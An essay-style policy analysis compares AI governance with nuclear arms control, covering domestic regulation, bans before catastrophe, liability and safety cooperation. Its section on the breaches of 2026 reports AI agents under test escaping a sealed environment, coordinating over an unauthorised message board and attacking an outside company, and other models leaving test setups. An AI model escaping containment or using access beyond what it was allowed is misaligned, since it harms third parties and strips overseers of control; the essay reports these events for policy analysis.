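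Private control has one advantage for supporters of limits, which is that a government can inspect a company's offices, fine it or revoke its licence. The United States could do none of this to the Soviet Union, which had an army and a seat on the Security Council. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. That order makes sense for licences, tests and security rules, which protect a country's own people and produce the records that foreign inspectors would need. It makes less sense for a halt to superintelligence, because in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would keep racing after one country had stopped.

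*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that traditional arms control is a poor fit for human-level AI. It proposes new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Such a cartel might restrain its members, but it would have to decide how to treat products that serve both purposes.

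### Limits before a catastrophe

The first nuclear test ban came 18 years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed the world what nuclear weapons do. Limits on superintelligence would have to come before any comparable disaster. LaRoche and Panda think AI has not yet had a moment that turned fear into political action, and that waiting for one would be too dangerous. Garton Ash (2026) asks whether such a moment is coming in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*

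Waiting for an unmistakable disaster before acting is especially dangerous if the first one might cause human extinction. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a terrible but survivable AI accident would precede an extinction. A government that waits for that accident does nothing about the other 40 percent of the danger, and even if the accident does come first, many people die before the government acts.

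Attempts at restraint before the bomb existed had little success. In early 1939 Szilard urged physicists to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace that found Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous results, though they probably contributed to later censorship.

Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone used it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons designed to blind people. In both cases, armed forces gave up something they had little need for, but superintelligence is much more attractive.

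Hiroshima also did not lead directly to the nuclear treaties. After the bombing, the first major proposal to control nuclear weapons failed, and both superpowers built thousands of them. Limits came shortly after smaller events, the fallout on a Japanese fishing boat in 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. LaRoche and Panda recall that during the crisis a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, and that American fighters carrying nuclear weapons went to escort a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Within ten months of the crisis, Washington and Moscow had a direct communications link and a test ban. A close call can therefore prompt limits without mass deaths, if leaders recognise it as one.

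LaRoche and Panda argue that the nuclear order owes part of its good record to luck. *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, Digi24's Romanian summary of their essay, warns in its headline that luck can run out. If they are right, even an AI treaty that copied the nuclear one perfectly might fail.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped a supposedly sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gibbons describes how they set up an unauthorised message board, divided into teams, and exploited a flaw to reach the internet because they needed outside information to complete their task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages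 and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google and Meta have also disclosed that models left their test environments, according to LaRoche and Panda.

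These incidents are good evidence on one disputed point, whether developers will catch and correct misbehaviour before they trust a system with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered, and the company took a week to trace it. A more capable system might do irreversible damage in that time.

These episodes are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, nobody died, and engineers can fix the particular flaws the agents exploited. Someone who already thought the danger was serious can see an early warning that people could lose control of AI, while a sceptic can see bad security that the company then investigated. LaRoche and Panda think the episodes are too ambiguous and too far from most people's lives to sustain political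 pressure for long-term oversight.

The breaches resemble the fishing boat incident more than Hiroshima. They showed that experts had misjudged a technology they were testing, but they caused no harm as easy to understand as the boat's sick crew and contaminated fish. The breaches have already prompted bills and voluntary pauses. In the earlier example, however, governments would restrain themselves without enforcement only if they put the danger above 10 percent, and a breach without casualties is unlikely to convince many leaders that the danger is that high.

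### Learning from the differences

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the two technologies differ in most of the ways critics describe, but she thinks the critics overlook how an analogy can still be useful. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe a new situation precisely even where it differs from the old one. It can also make ambitious proposals seem possible. And discovering that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful too.

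She is right that comparisons can teach in this way, but only if people examine the differences. Her review included only works that engage seriously with nuclear history, so it can't show how often politicians use the analogy carelessly. Gibbons gives an example. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary has since called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The commission and the secretary both took the urge to win a race from nuclear history.

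Some lessons from nuclear weapons still apply. The Baruch Plan's failure suggests that a rival won't accept terms that preserve someone else's lead, and secrecy delays rivals only briefly. Mutual vulnerability is also still a sound basis for agreement, but governments would first have to believe that they are all vulnerable. Nuclear states usually demonstrate this with a second-strike force, and nothing equivalent exists for loss of control.

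The lessons from nuclear power plants apply more easily to AI than those from arsenals, because private companies run many reactors and sell the electricity. Several works in Hatz's review recommend requiring AI developers to show that risks stay below a fixed threshold before they proceed, as reactor operators must. Gabriel Weil and other legal scholars have debated how liability law should treat AI disasters. One work in the review proposes borrowing from nuclear liability law, which typically holds the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. Insurance would give companies a financial reason to avoid a disaster that kills a million people, but it can't do the same for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

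Nuclear history also offers a guide to cooperation between rivals on safety. Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding found that more complex technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. American and Chinese developers could probably exchange simple advice on how to contain agents during tests long before they were willing to explain how their best models work.
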